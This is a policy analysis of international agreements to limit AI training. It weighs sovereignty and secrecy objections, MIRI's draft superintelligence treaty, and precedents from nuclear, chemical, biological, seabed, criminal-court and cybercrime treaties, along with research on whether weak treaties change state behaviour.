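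The legal basis for restricting remote access to chips is uncertain even in American law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules. The bureau had also backed a bill to give it the power to regulate that access. The restriction weakens the American objection to foreign rules, because the United States now imposes similar rules itself.

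### Secrets and latecomers

One objection to inspecting training runs is that inspectors might learn how to copy the model, or see military work and customers' data. Governments have seldom stated this objection in public statements on AI, but they make allowance for it in their commitments, as with the Paris Call's exception for sensitive results. A state can accept foreign inspectors by treaty, so the difficulty is practical rather than legal. Companies often most want to hide the evidence that inspectors would find most useful.

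Governments that are behind in AI worry that limits would keep them behind. Pakistan's defence minister told the Security Council that AI "must not become a tool of coercion or technological monopoly". Algeria's foreign minister said Africa had 18 percent of the world's population but 1 percent of its capacity to store and process data. China's Initiative opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", which is fairly obviously aimed at American chip controls.

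A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, shows why latecomers' objections have some merit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to ban training above 10²⁴ operations. MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate that developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount by 2025. Under the treaty, the owners of those models could keep using them, while a country without such a model could not train its own.

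The leading country would lose something too, since the plan, as Scher and colleagues admit, gives up the American lead. Latecomers could get access to existing models and computing in return for accepting the limit. That might satisfy a government that wants AI for its hospitals, but probably not one that wants to stop depending on foreign companies.

The United States and China both court such governments by promising them sovereignty. For Kratsios, sovereignty means buying the best technology, preferably American, and running it under local control. China told the UN's AI dialogue in July 2026 that countries should be free to choose AI products without taking sides, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). Neither approach gives the governments buying AI much say over how companies train the models.

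### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and eleven co-authors, proposes a way to avoid several of these objections. An international organisation would set minimum standards for overseeing AI and certify states whose laws and regulators met them, leaving each state to license its own companies. Members would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling those states the chips needed for training.

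An agreement that each government enforces at home respects the limit on enforcement in the *Lotus* case. It applies to private companies through national law. Auditors could spend more time examining regulators than models, which would expose fewer secrets. Some secrets would still be exposed, because auditors who never saw a training run would have to trust the regulator's account of it.

In the four-state example, if the organisation certified B because B supervises its companies well at home, the company could still train its model in A, which is uncertified. Members would therefore have to check both where the company is based and where it trained the model. In a federation, one lax province could also cause the whole country to lose its certificate.

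The import ban is the weakest part. Customs officers have no way to tell whether AI helped to design a car component or write the software in a washing machine. Members could also face challenges under trade law unless an exception covered the ban. The largest difficulty is political, because members would have to give up American AI services if the United States failed or refused certification. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that over three-quarters of the billion people on America's leading AI platforms live outside the United States. Those users give foreign governments some leverage over American companies, but any government that cut them off would face complaints from voters.

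### Duties at home and conditions on sale

A more modest treaty would require each state to control only the training on its own territory. This design is the easiest to defend against complaints about sovereignty, since no state claims authority over another's data centres. It would work reasonably well if every state with large data centres joined. If one stayed out, a company could rent computing there, and moving its training might take only weeks if the chips were already installed. The treaty could reduce this risk by also making each state responsible for its own companies' training abroad. International law allows that, although the state would still depend on foreign governments for evidence.

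A state can set conditions on sale without cooperation from the state where training happens. State D can require a test report before a company sells there, and several states can recognise one another's tests. These conditions suit harms that arise when people use a model, such as fraud or dangerous medical advice. They do little about a model that is dangerous before anyone buys it. If a company keeps a model for its own research, D has no sale to refuse. The same is true if the company has published the weights, though D can still fine it if it has assets there.

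A small state's conditions may also have little effect, because a company would lose little money by leaving a small market. Joint conditions from a large group of states would have more effect, but each member would be tempted to admit the newest model while the others waited for its test results. The group would therefore face the same free-rider problem as a treaty on emissions.

### MIRI's draft and states that refuse to join

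MIRI's draft begins with ordinary duties. Each party would prohibit work on superintelligence within its "borders and jurisdictions" and move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into monitored facilities. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. This requirement makes the secrecy objection about as strong as it could be, even though officials would review sensitive data in person at the facility.

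According to MIRI, parties to the draft would also make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world. This is legally conventional, because states can regulate what their own nationals do abroad. But a researcher who moved to a non-member state could not be arrested until they travelled to a country willing to do it.

States outside the agreement would lose access to advanced chips, and members could ban imports of their AI services. Governments are generally free to refuse trade unless they have promised otherwise in trade agreements. If sanctions failed, however, the draft would allow cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence, including those in states that never joined.

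MIRI includes this power because one reckless project anywhere could undo everyone else's restraint. It argues that governments that understood the danger might attack anyway, so a treaty should offer them other options first and set limits on force. But a treaty can't remove the rights of a state that hasn't accepted it. The UN Charter forbids force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and it prevails over other treaties. An attack on a data centre that had not yet harmed anyone would be hard to call self-defence. MIRI cites the Council's enforcement powers as a precedent, but those powers belong to the Council, where five states have a veto.

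The draft's safeguard is also weak. An Executive Council would review whether an attack had been necessary and proportionate, but at first its only members would be the United States and China, and it would act by unanimous consent. It could not easily find either country at fault without that country's own vote. A party that left the agreement could still face the same measures, which gives a cautious government another reason not to join.

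MIRI doesn't expect states to accept all this at once. In its proposed first stage, the United States and China would promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Each would begin tracking chips and AI research in its own territory and share limited information with the other.

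## How earlier regimes met the same objections

Long before AI, governments objected to foreign inspectors and foreign rules in negotiations over atomic energy, chemical weapons, germ warfare, seabed mining, war crimes and hacking. In some of those negotiations, drafters changed the text and the objecting states joined. In others, a state got the changes it wanted and still stayed out, or would probably have refused any version.

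### The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control of atomic energy to a UN commission of twelve states. It grew out of a report by consultants to the US State Department, who had concluded that inspection alone would fail. According to a 1972 study for the US Congress, they reasoned that most of the steps in making reactor fuel are also steps in making a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended. They also expected the job to take so many inspectors that Americans would resent them as much as anyone else would.

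The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority run the dangerous work itself, from mining uranium to operating the reactors that make plutonium. A government that mined its own uranium would then be in breach, whatever its purpose.

American businesses objected before the Soviet Union did. A mining executive told Baruch that international administration would upset wages and be very hard to manage. Baruch's team replaced ownership of the mines with a vaguer "dominion" over them, and the UN commission's first report said owning the mines was not mandatory.

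The Soviet objection was much broader. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, said in July 1946 that inspection was incompatible with state sovereignty. He later said that international ownership would lead to interference in matters "completely within the domestic jurisdiction of a State". Baruch replied that every treaty reduces sovereignty a little, and that the freedom to make treaties is itself part of sovereignty. Gromyko also demanded that existing bombs, which only the United States had, be destroyed before anyone signed a treaty, according to the press report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*.

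The Soviet position softened on paper that autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. A scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Molotov then proposed special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved. But the Soviet Union had a veto in the Council, which might have made it hard for the inspectors to act against it.

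In December the commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Different wording would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviet Union had grounds for complaint, since the United States would have kept its bombs while the control system was being built. American officials also had little reason to hurry. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to catch up. Two leading scientific advisers had correctly estimated three or four years.

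### The limits on nuclear inspectors

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their peaceful nuclear material. The nuclear powers did not have to accept such checks. West Germany, Japan and other industrial states worried that inspectors would expose trade secrets and hold back their nuclear industries, while the nuclear powers' industries went unchecked.

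Several of these states signed the treaty but refused to ratify it until they had seen the inspection rules. A committee wrote the rules in 82 sessions in 1970 and 1971. Ungerer (1971), West Germany's representative in Vienna, described in *Safeguards* what the industrial states had won. Inspectors would normally check a plant only at "strategic points" the state and the agency had chosen together. The rules capped the amount of inspection, let a state turn down individual inspectors, and limited the information it had to supply. The agency would mostly verify each state's own accounts of its nuclear material.

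These limits worked because inspectors could learn a lot without seeing how a plant operated. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 900 and ships out 880. It should have 120 kilograms left. If inspectors find only 115, then either 5 kilograms are missing or a measurement is wrong, and they can investigate without knowing how the machinery works. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, who attended many of the meetings, wanted inspectors to treat each part of the industry as a closed block in this way.

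The main states that objected to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty joined once they had inspection rules they could accept. The IAEA's *Ready for negotiation* (1971) reported that 63 states without nuclear weapons had ratified the treaty by March 1971, while the committee was still finishing its work. West Germany followed in 1975 and Japan in 1976, and the treaty now has 191 parties. Ungerer thought that a failure in the committee would have hindered or even prevented ratification in a number of countries.

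The drawback was that inspectors looked mainly at what governments had declared. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, people began to ask whether inspectors would have caught any misuse of it in time, according to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997). These doubts proved justified after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting.

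Governments responded with a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, document the talks of 1996 and 1997. The protocol came 26 years after the original rules and binds only states that accept it. Iran applied it for a time without ratifying it and stopped in 2021. Even so, the compromise was probably a good one, because a non-proliferation treaty without West Germany and Japan would have left out two of the states most able to build a bomb.

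### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and requires private companies that handle certain chemicals to declare them and accept routine inspections. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory.

American senators and companies feared that foreign inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention would search private property without a warrant and carry off trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* lists two main concerns in the ratification debate, the protection of businesses and doubt that the treaty would disarm anyone. These objections were about inspectors and other countries' honesty much more than the ban itself. The United States had already decided to give up chemical weapons, and Congress ordered the destruction of most of the stockpile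 in 1985, according to Tucker's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow reservations to its articles, so the US Senate attached conditions to its own consent and made them binding on the president. Clinton's *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) reports a vote of 74 to 26, with 28 conditions. According to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*, supporters and opponents had agreed on these conditions and had dropped five others that would have made ratification impossible.

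Three of the conditions set by the U.S. Senate (1997) dealt with searches and secrets. Inspectors would need a warrant if an owner refused them entry. No sample taken in the United States could go to a foreign laboratory. The United States would withhold half its annual contribution to the inspecting organisation if one of the organisation's officials leaked an American company's secrets and kept his legal immunity.

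The U.S. Congress (1998) then passed a law to carry out the convention. When international inspectors ask to visit a private plant, officials first seek consent from the owner, who may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government can get a warrant by showing that the plant is on the list of declared sites and that the inspectors chose it properly. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, so a judge must find probable cause that somebody has broken the law.

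An FBI agent goes with the inspectors, but officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies aren't allowed to, presumably so that a weapons inspection can't turn into a pollution case. The inspectors can't see research, pricing or personnel data unless the convention requires it. The president can also refuse any inspection that could threaten national security.

The warrant rules fit reasonably well with the convention, which lets a state take account of its constitutional limits on searches. The president's power to refuse inspections conflicts with it, because a party has no right to turn away a challenge inspection. A state with something to hide could also adopt the same exception.

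The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention four days before it entered into force in April 1997. China ratified on the same day as the United States, and Russia, Iran and Pakistan did so that autumn. The convention now has 193 parties. They have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, and the United States finished the last of them in 2023.

It is hard to say how much harm the American exemptions did, because no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The OPCW (2025), which carries out the convention's inspections, was still reporting on its readiness to conduct one. The exemptions may have discouraged requests, but governments also had ordinary diplomatic reasons not to accuse each other.

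### Bond and the power to carry out a treaty

The 1998 law also made it a federal crime for any person to use a chemical weapon, and it defined the term very broadly. Prosecutors applied it to Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist who had spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox and car door handles of a woman pregnant by Bond's husband. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb, and Bond received six years in prison.

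Bond argued that Congress could not use a treaty to take over ordinary criminal law, which belongs to the states. But in *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 case about migratory birds, the Supreme Court had held that if a treaty is valid, so is a law needed to carry it out. In 2014 the Court unanimously overturned Bond's conviction. The majority left the 1920 ruling alone and held that Congress had not meant the law she was convicted under to cover a local assault of this kind. Three justices would have limited the treaty power itself. One of them, Samuel Alito, would have confined it to "matters of legitimate international concern".

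*Bond* poses little threat to an American law that implemented an AI treaty by limiting very large training runs. Such runs are plainly of international concern, and Congress could also rely on its power to regulate commerce, which the Court did not consider in *Bond*. A law that criminalized adjusting a small model on a home computer would be easier to challenge.

In one of its 1997 conditions, the Senate declared that it would consider agreements only as treaties if they reduce or limit American arms "in a militarily significant manner." If senators came to see advanced AI as a weapon, they could demand a two-thirds vote on an agreement to limit it.

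### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. The Soviet Union, one of its three depositaries, ran an enormous secret programme in breach of it, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Negotiators began work on an inspection protocol in 1995, and by 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants, and to accept some random visits and investigations of suspected violations.

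The draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention provided for visits to facilities, and American drug companies and defence officials feared for their secrets. American negotiators had worked for years to limit the visits. The draft called them "transparency" visits and let the host decide how much to show. In July 2001 Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, rejected the whole text. He said it would not catch cheats but would put biodefence work and business secrets at risk, and that the United States could not support it even with changes.

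It was hard to answer both parts of this objection, that visits threatened secrets and that they were useless. Each limit that protected secrets also made a visit less likely to find anything. The stronger visits that European governments wanted would have put more secrets at risk.

Part of the objection was technically sound, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample, using the same equipment that makes vaccines. But a government that believed this and still wanted inspection would have proposed a better way to inspect, and the United States offered mainly national laws and voluntary steps. Weeks later the press revealed secret American biodefence projects, including a small germ factory that officials had built in Nevada to see whether terrorists could build one. Officials considered the work legal, but declaring it would have been uncomfortable.

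The negotiators of a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention worked by consensus, so the United States' refusal to accept the draft was enough to end the talks. Several other governments had complaints of their own but never had to decide whether to accept it. The convention has nearly 190 parties and still has no inspectors. In 2022, its members set up a working group that took up verification again.

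### Seabed mining

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea called the minerals under international waters "the common heritage of mankind". It created an International Seabed Authority to license mining there and gave the Authority its own mining company, the Enterprise. Private miners would have had to sell the Enterprise their technology on commercial terms, and the Authority could have limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

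President Reagan refused to sign. His administration objected to the technology sales and production limits, to the lack of an assured American seat on the Authority's governing council, and to a rule that let three-quarters of the members change the mining system for everyone. Britain and West Germany did not sign either.

By November 1993 sixty states had ratified the convention, enough to bring it into force a year later. Nearly all of them were developing countries, so the Authority was about to open without most of the states that could pay for it or mine the seabed. The UN secretary-general had already begun informal talks, and in July 1994 governments adopted a new agreement on the mining chapter.

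The 1994 agreement removed the compulsory technology sales, the production limits and the rule on changing the system. It freed members from financing the Enterprise, let groups of states with major interests block decisions, and reserved a council seat for the country with the largest economy, the United States. Miners still had to give the Authority one of every two sites they explored.

The drafters also avoided the slow process of amending a treaty. Members read the agreement and the original chapter as a single text, and the agreement prevails where the two conflict. Any state that now joins the convention accepts both.

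Germany joined in 1994, Japan and France in 1996 and Britain in 1997. China and Russia also joined in those years, and the convention now has about 170 parties. The United States signed the 1994 agreement but has never joined the convention. A Senate committee backed joining in 2004 and again in 2007, but the full Senate did not vote either time. In 2012 thirty-four senators said they would vote no, which was enough to block it.

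Those senators objected to paying mining royalties to an international body and to giving it authority over Americans, and only abolishing the system would have satisfied them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining licences under American law, including for international waters. Developing countries had given up promised technology and influence partly to bring in the United States, which never joined, though the other industrial states did.

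### The International Criminal Court

The Rome Statute of 1998 created a permanent court to try people for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The court can try a national of any country if the crime took place on a member's territory. The United States objected that this exposed its soldiers to a court it had not joined.

The legal argument resembles the one in the *Lotus* case. Supporters of the international court say that a state can try foreigners for crimes committed on its soil and can hand that power to the court. American officials replied that accepting a foreign country's courts when you go there is different from accepting an international prosecutor whom your government never agreed to.

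Negotiators of the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, met some American concerns. The court can take a case only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to genuinely investigate or prosecute it, and the Security Council can suspend a case for twelve months at a time. But the United States also wanted to require the consent of the accused person's own state. The conference refused, because any government could then have protected its soldiers by staying out of the treaty. It adopted the statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions.

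More than 120 states joined the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. President Clinton signed it for the United States in December 2000, but in May 2002 the Bush administration told the UN that it did not intend to ratify, which ended the country's duty as a signatory not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The administration then made agreements with about a hundred countries, which promised not to surrender Americans to the court.

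Members did grant the exemption for one later crime, aggression, which means starting an illegal war. The terms they agreed on in 2010 exclude nationals of states outside the court unless the Security Council refers the case. The United States, Russia and China stayed out anyway. Because of the exemption, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 the court could investigate Russian war crimes there but could not charge Russia's leaders with starting the war. European governments are now setting up a special tribunal, largely to fill this gap.

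The United States has been inconsistent in objecting to the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over nationals of non-member states. Neither Russia nor Israel is a member. When the court issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023, President Biden called it justified. After it issued one for Israel's prime minister, President Trump authorised sanctions on court officials in February 2025. The Pentagon was more consistent, and for months resisted sharing evidence about Russia with the court because of the precedent that would set.

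### Police access to data abroad

The Budapest Convention helps police in different countries cooperate on cybercrime. Article 32(b) lets investigators in one member state obtain data stored in another without asking its government, if a person with lawful authority over the data consents. Russia objected that this violated its sovereignty.

Russia had some reason for concern. In 2000 FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview, captured their passwords and copied files from computers in Russia. The Russian security service later opened a criminal case against one of the agents. Article 32(b) wouldn't have allowed the copying, since nobody had consented, but the operation showed how foreign police might behave.

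In 2005 President Putin authorised Russia to sign the convention on condition that members reconsider the article. The members did not change it, and he withdrew the authorisation in 2008. In 2014 they issued guidance interpreting the article narrowly, but Russia still did not join. About eighty states have joined, including the United States and Japan.

Russia campaigned for a UN cybercrime treaty, and the General Assembly adopted one without a vote in December 2024. It has no equivalent of Article 32(b) of the Budapest Convention. The UN treaty's article on sovereignty bars a state from exercising jurisdiction on another's territory, so investigators normally have to go through the other government. More than sixty states signed in Hanoi in October 2025, including Russia, China and Britain, but the United States did not. The treaty needs forty ratifications to enter into force.

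One drawback is that a government can be slow to answer a request or can refuse it. The UN convention also covers sharing electronic evidence on any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups fear that governments will use it to pursue journalists and critics under harsh national laws.

Russia's signature suggests that its objection to the clause was sincere. But the signature doesn't show that Russia wants effective investigations, since the new text lets it refuse many requests about hackers on its own territory.

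### Telling a drafting problem from a refusal

| Case | Change to meet the objection | Who joined afterwards | Main cost | What the objection was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Softer control of mines, for American companies | No treaty | No control before the Soviet bomb | A refusal |
| Nuclear safeguards | Agreed inspection points and caps on effort | West Germany, Japan | Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme | A drafting problem |
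| Chemical weapons | Warrants, no samples abroad, presidential refusal | United States | An exception that others can copy | Mostly a drafting problem |
| Biological weapons protocol | Softer visits | No protocol | No inspectors | Mostly a refusal |
| Seabed mining | Most of the contested mining rules removed | Most industrial states, but not the United States | Developing countries lost technology and influence | A drafting problem for most, a refusal for some US senators |
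| International Criminal Court | Priority for national courts, and later an exemption for aggression | More than 120 states, but not the United States | No aggression case against Russia's leaders | A refusal |
| Cybercrime | No direct access in the UN treaty | Russia has signed | Slower access to evidence | Mixed |

The best evidence about an objection is what the state does once it gets the change it asked for. West Germany and Japan named the limits they wanted on inspectors, got them and ratified. Negotiators usually need to judge an objection earlier, and it helps to ask whether the state objects to a particular clause. Reagan's complaints about seabed mining could be written as amendments, and most of them were, but no redrafting of an inspection system could satisfy Gromyko's claim that inspection contradicts sovereignty.

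A government's conduct outside the talks can also help show whether it means what it says in them. The United States was already destroying its chemical weapons when it argued over warrants for inspections, while Stalin was building an atomic bomb when he approved special inspection bodies. Another test is whether a state makes the same objection when the rule would hurt a rival. American presidents did not do so with the International Criminal Court.

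These signs can be misleading. Gromyko's remark about Stalin's intentions came about forty years after the talks. A state can also be divided, as the United States was over the seabed, when presidents of both parties accepted the revised text but a minority of senators did not. And a state may sincerely believe that inspection cannot work, as with the biological weapons protocol, and therefore reject every draft.

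By these standards, Kratsios's claim that AI governance "must be local" resembles Gromyko's objection, because it names no clause to change. Sacks's complaint that nobody can verify China's compliance is more useful, because negotiators could propose a specific inspection scheme and see whether the United States changed its position. The American demand to leave companies out of the Council of Europe's AI convention was as specific as Reagan's complaints. Negotiators largely met it, and the United States signed without ratifying, as it had with the seabed agreement.

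In both cases the concessions stayed in the text for everyone. Drafters could instead write a concession that lapses if the state that asked for it hasn't ratified within, say, five years. This would annoy that state, and other members might have come to like the looser rule by then, but the state would at least have to ratify to keep the concession.

### Where the comparison with AI training fails

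MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a different text from the draft by Scher and colleagues, borrows several of the earlier concessions. The inspected country could reject individual inspectors and would face at most twenty challenge inspections a year. Inspectors would pass on only information relevant to the treaty. Countries would declare all their larger clusters of AI chips within 120 days. An undeclared cluster would be a breach whatever its use, which is the same argument the consultants made about uranium mines in 1946.

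But MIRI also wants access to a suspected site within 24 hours. If Congress copied its 1998 law, the owner of an American data centre could refuse, and officials would then have to show a judge probable cause. A satellite picture and an anonymous tip might not meet that standard.

Large training runs are easier to find than a germ laboratory because they need thousands of specialised chips, which come from a small number of factories, and enough electricity to be noticed. The 1946 consultants thought that a serious effort to build bombs, from the mine onwards, would be too large to hide, and much the same is true of today's largest training runs. Better algorithms could change that by reducing the computation needed. Control of uranium faced a similar problem, because prospectors soon found the ore in places where nobody had expected it in 1946.

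Activity in a data centre is much harder to check than activity in a nuclear fuel plant. Uranium accounting works because a kilogram that leaves one place must turn up somewhere else. Inspectors can count chips in the same way, but this method can't detect the copying of a model's weights, because the original stays where it was. Counting chips also doesn't show what they have been used to compute.

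Chemical inspectors can take a sample and test it for a banned substance. There is no close equivalent to this test for a data centre, because the same chips can train a forbidden model one week and run a permitted one the next. One method in MIRI's draft is to rerun a declared computation at the inspectors' own facility and compare the results. Inspectors would need the company's code and data, which are among the things it most wants to protect. The rule against sending samples abroad would also matter far more for AI, because a copy of the weights is the entire product. Inspectors would probably have to run these tests on site, on equipment that both sides trusted.

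The timing is also different. When governments rewrote the seabed rules, commercial mining in international waters hadn't begun, so a concession cost nobody any current income. AI companies already earn billions from the models a treaty would cover. The IAEA could also tolerate weak inspection rules for 26 years because few countries could exploit them. Any company or government with enough chips could exploit a similar gap in an AI treaty.

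## Whether weak or non-binding text changes behaviour

Most AI agreements have no inspectors and no penalties, so they work only if governments choose to comply. On other subjects, states comply with most of the treaties they join, even though they seldom punish each other for breaches. In the early 1990s Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes, Oran Young and other scholars concluded that enforcement hardly mattered. They argued that states broke treaties mostly because the wording was unclear, because they lacked the means to comply, or because circumstances had changed. They therefore expected better dispute procedures, aid and openness to do more good than threats.

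Downs and colleagues, whose tariff model linked deep agreements to strong threats, answered with a story about school orchestras. A school board member hears that her district's orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less. She goes to fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts about the same small number of mistakes in each. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

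Governments choose which treaties to join, so a low rate of violations may only show that they promised what they already meant to do. Political scientists call this the selection problem. To measure a treaty's effect, researchers have to estimate what its members would have done without it.

This makes some famous agreements look less impressive. The United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their land-based missile launchers in 1972, when the United States was building none. A later agreement, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the early cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol.

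States have also broken demanding agreements on purpose. A 1920s naval treaty limited the size of warships, but Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20 percent larger than they had announced. Neither unclear wording nor a lack of money explains these violations. Governments strengthened the enforcement of trade rules as they agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers. A country that lost a case under the old rules could veto the ruling, but under the World Trade Organization a ruling stands unless every member votes to reject it.

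The nuclear treaties from the end of the Cold War are an awkward exception to the theory that deep agreements need enforcement. One of them cut the two sides' warheads by about 40 percent with no strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so the treaties may have changed behaviour much less than the size of the cuts suggests. That is probably right, but a critic could object that the same reply would dismiss any deep agreement that worked without penalties, since one can always say that its members had changed their minds.

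The Council of Europe's AI convention is an example of the selection problem. The EU will probably comply with it very well, but because the EU is relying on laws it already has, its compliance won't be evidence that the convention changed anything.

### The dispute over the IMF's Article VIII

Researchers have tried to separate a promise's effect from the reasons for making it. The best-known attempt concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's governing treaty. Members that accept the article promise not to restrict payments to foreigners for ordinary transactions such as imports. Members don't have to accept it, so researchers can compare those that did with those that didn't.

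In data on up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 percent of yearly observations, compared with 76 percent for countries that had not. In a study published in 2000, the American political scientist Beth Simmons adjusted for economic conditions and estimated that accepting the article made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

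*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) reports that, among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before signing. The IMF usually urged countries to sign after they had lifted their restrictions. In a statistical model that allows for causes nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets, signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country had lifted them and had almost no effect after that.

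Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract governments that intend to comply and hold them to their promise later, when they are tempted to break it. They added that a government may lift restrictions early because it is preparing to sign, in which case the treaty partly caused the earlier change.

They also disputed the statistics. When they removed the correction for hidden causes from von Stein's model, the estimated first-year effect rose only from about 10 points to 14, so most of the gap between the two studies came from other choices, especially how each model handled time.

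Simmons and Hopkins then paired countries that signed with very similar countries that didn't. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories. A year after signing, the matched signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than the countries they were paired with, though the range of uncertainty was 4 to 43 points. About two-thirds of the matched signatories had restricted payments in the year before they signed, so most hadn't simply promised to continue what they were doing.

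Simmons and Hopkins accept that the matching can't rule out hidden differences between the pairs. The IMF also seldom let a country sign while it still had restrictions, so some of the effect may come from this entry condition. The promise probably still changed behaviour somewhat, but it was precise, with yearly IMF consultations and investors watching. Governments could sign the AI summit declarations without changing anything first, and nobody checks on them every year.

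### How states can keep a promise without a court

States that deal with each other repeatedly can enforce promises themselves, because each can stop cooperating if the other cheats. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998) traces this idea to theorists who applied it to arms levels and similar rivalries. The argument does not require the promises to be legally binding.

Suppose two states agree to restrain their AI programmes. In each round, each state receives R if both show restraint and P if neither does. A state that cheats while the other shows restraint receives T, which is more than R. The other state discovers the cheating after L rounds and then abandons restraint for good. As in the tariff model, δ is the weight a state gives to the next round relative to the present one.

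A state that keeps its promise receives R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats receives T for L rounds and P from then on. Keeping the promise is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) + P·δ^L/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The next table compares a strong deal (T = 10, R = 6, P = 2) with a weak one (T = 3.5, R = 3, P = 2).

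| | Strong deal | Weak deal |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per round over having no deal | 4 | 1 |
| Lowest δ if cheating is found after 1 round | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Lowest δ if cheating is found after 3 rounds | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Lowest δ if cheating is found after 6 rounds | 0.89 | 0.83 |

If δ is 0.7 and cheating takes three rounds to discover, the weak deal holds and the strong one collapses. The weak deal is then worth having, because each state gains 1 per round from it. But if inspectors could cut the delay to one round, the strong deal would hold too, and each state would gain 4. Governments that settle for a weak text because they can't detect cheating may therefore lose more than better detection would cost them.

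Vague wording can delay a response to cheating, just as slow detection can. If two governments disagree about what counts as cheating, they may argue for several rounds before either responds. The US–China incident channel has this problem, because without agreed reporting thresholds neither side can easily show that the other failed to report something.

The model also assumes that ending the deal hurts the cheater, which may be false for AI. Suppose secret training gave a state such a lead that it received 7 in every round after its cheating was discovered. Restraint would give it only 6, so it would do better by cheating at any value of δ. A government that expected the AI race to be decided within a few years would also care little about later rounds. In both cases, only a deal that prevented cheating, or exposed it almost at once, could last.

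### What 224 studies of treaties found

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched 24,096 records for quantitative studies of treaties' effects. They found 224 and combined the results of the 82 better ones. These covered 53 treaties, according to *Do international treaties work?*, a Nautilus interview about the review.

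*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. The only design feature linked to better results in these five areas was enforcement, which includes financial penalties and expulsion from a treaty body. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency had no detectable effect.

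This is bad news for the typical AI text, which promises transparency at most. It also conflicts with the repeated-game argument that faster detection makes deals easier to keep. One explanation is that transparency helps only when somebody responds to what it reveals. A country whose exports face an illegal tariff has a reason to retaliate. Many human rights treaties require governments to publish reports, but other governments have little reason to retaliate because they seldom lose anything directly when a state mistreats its own citizens.

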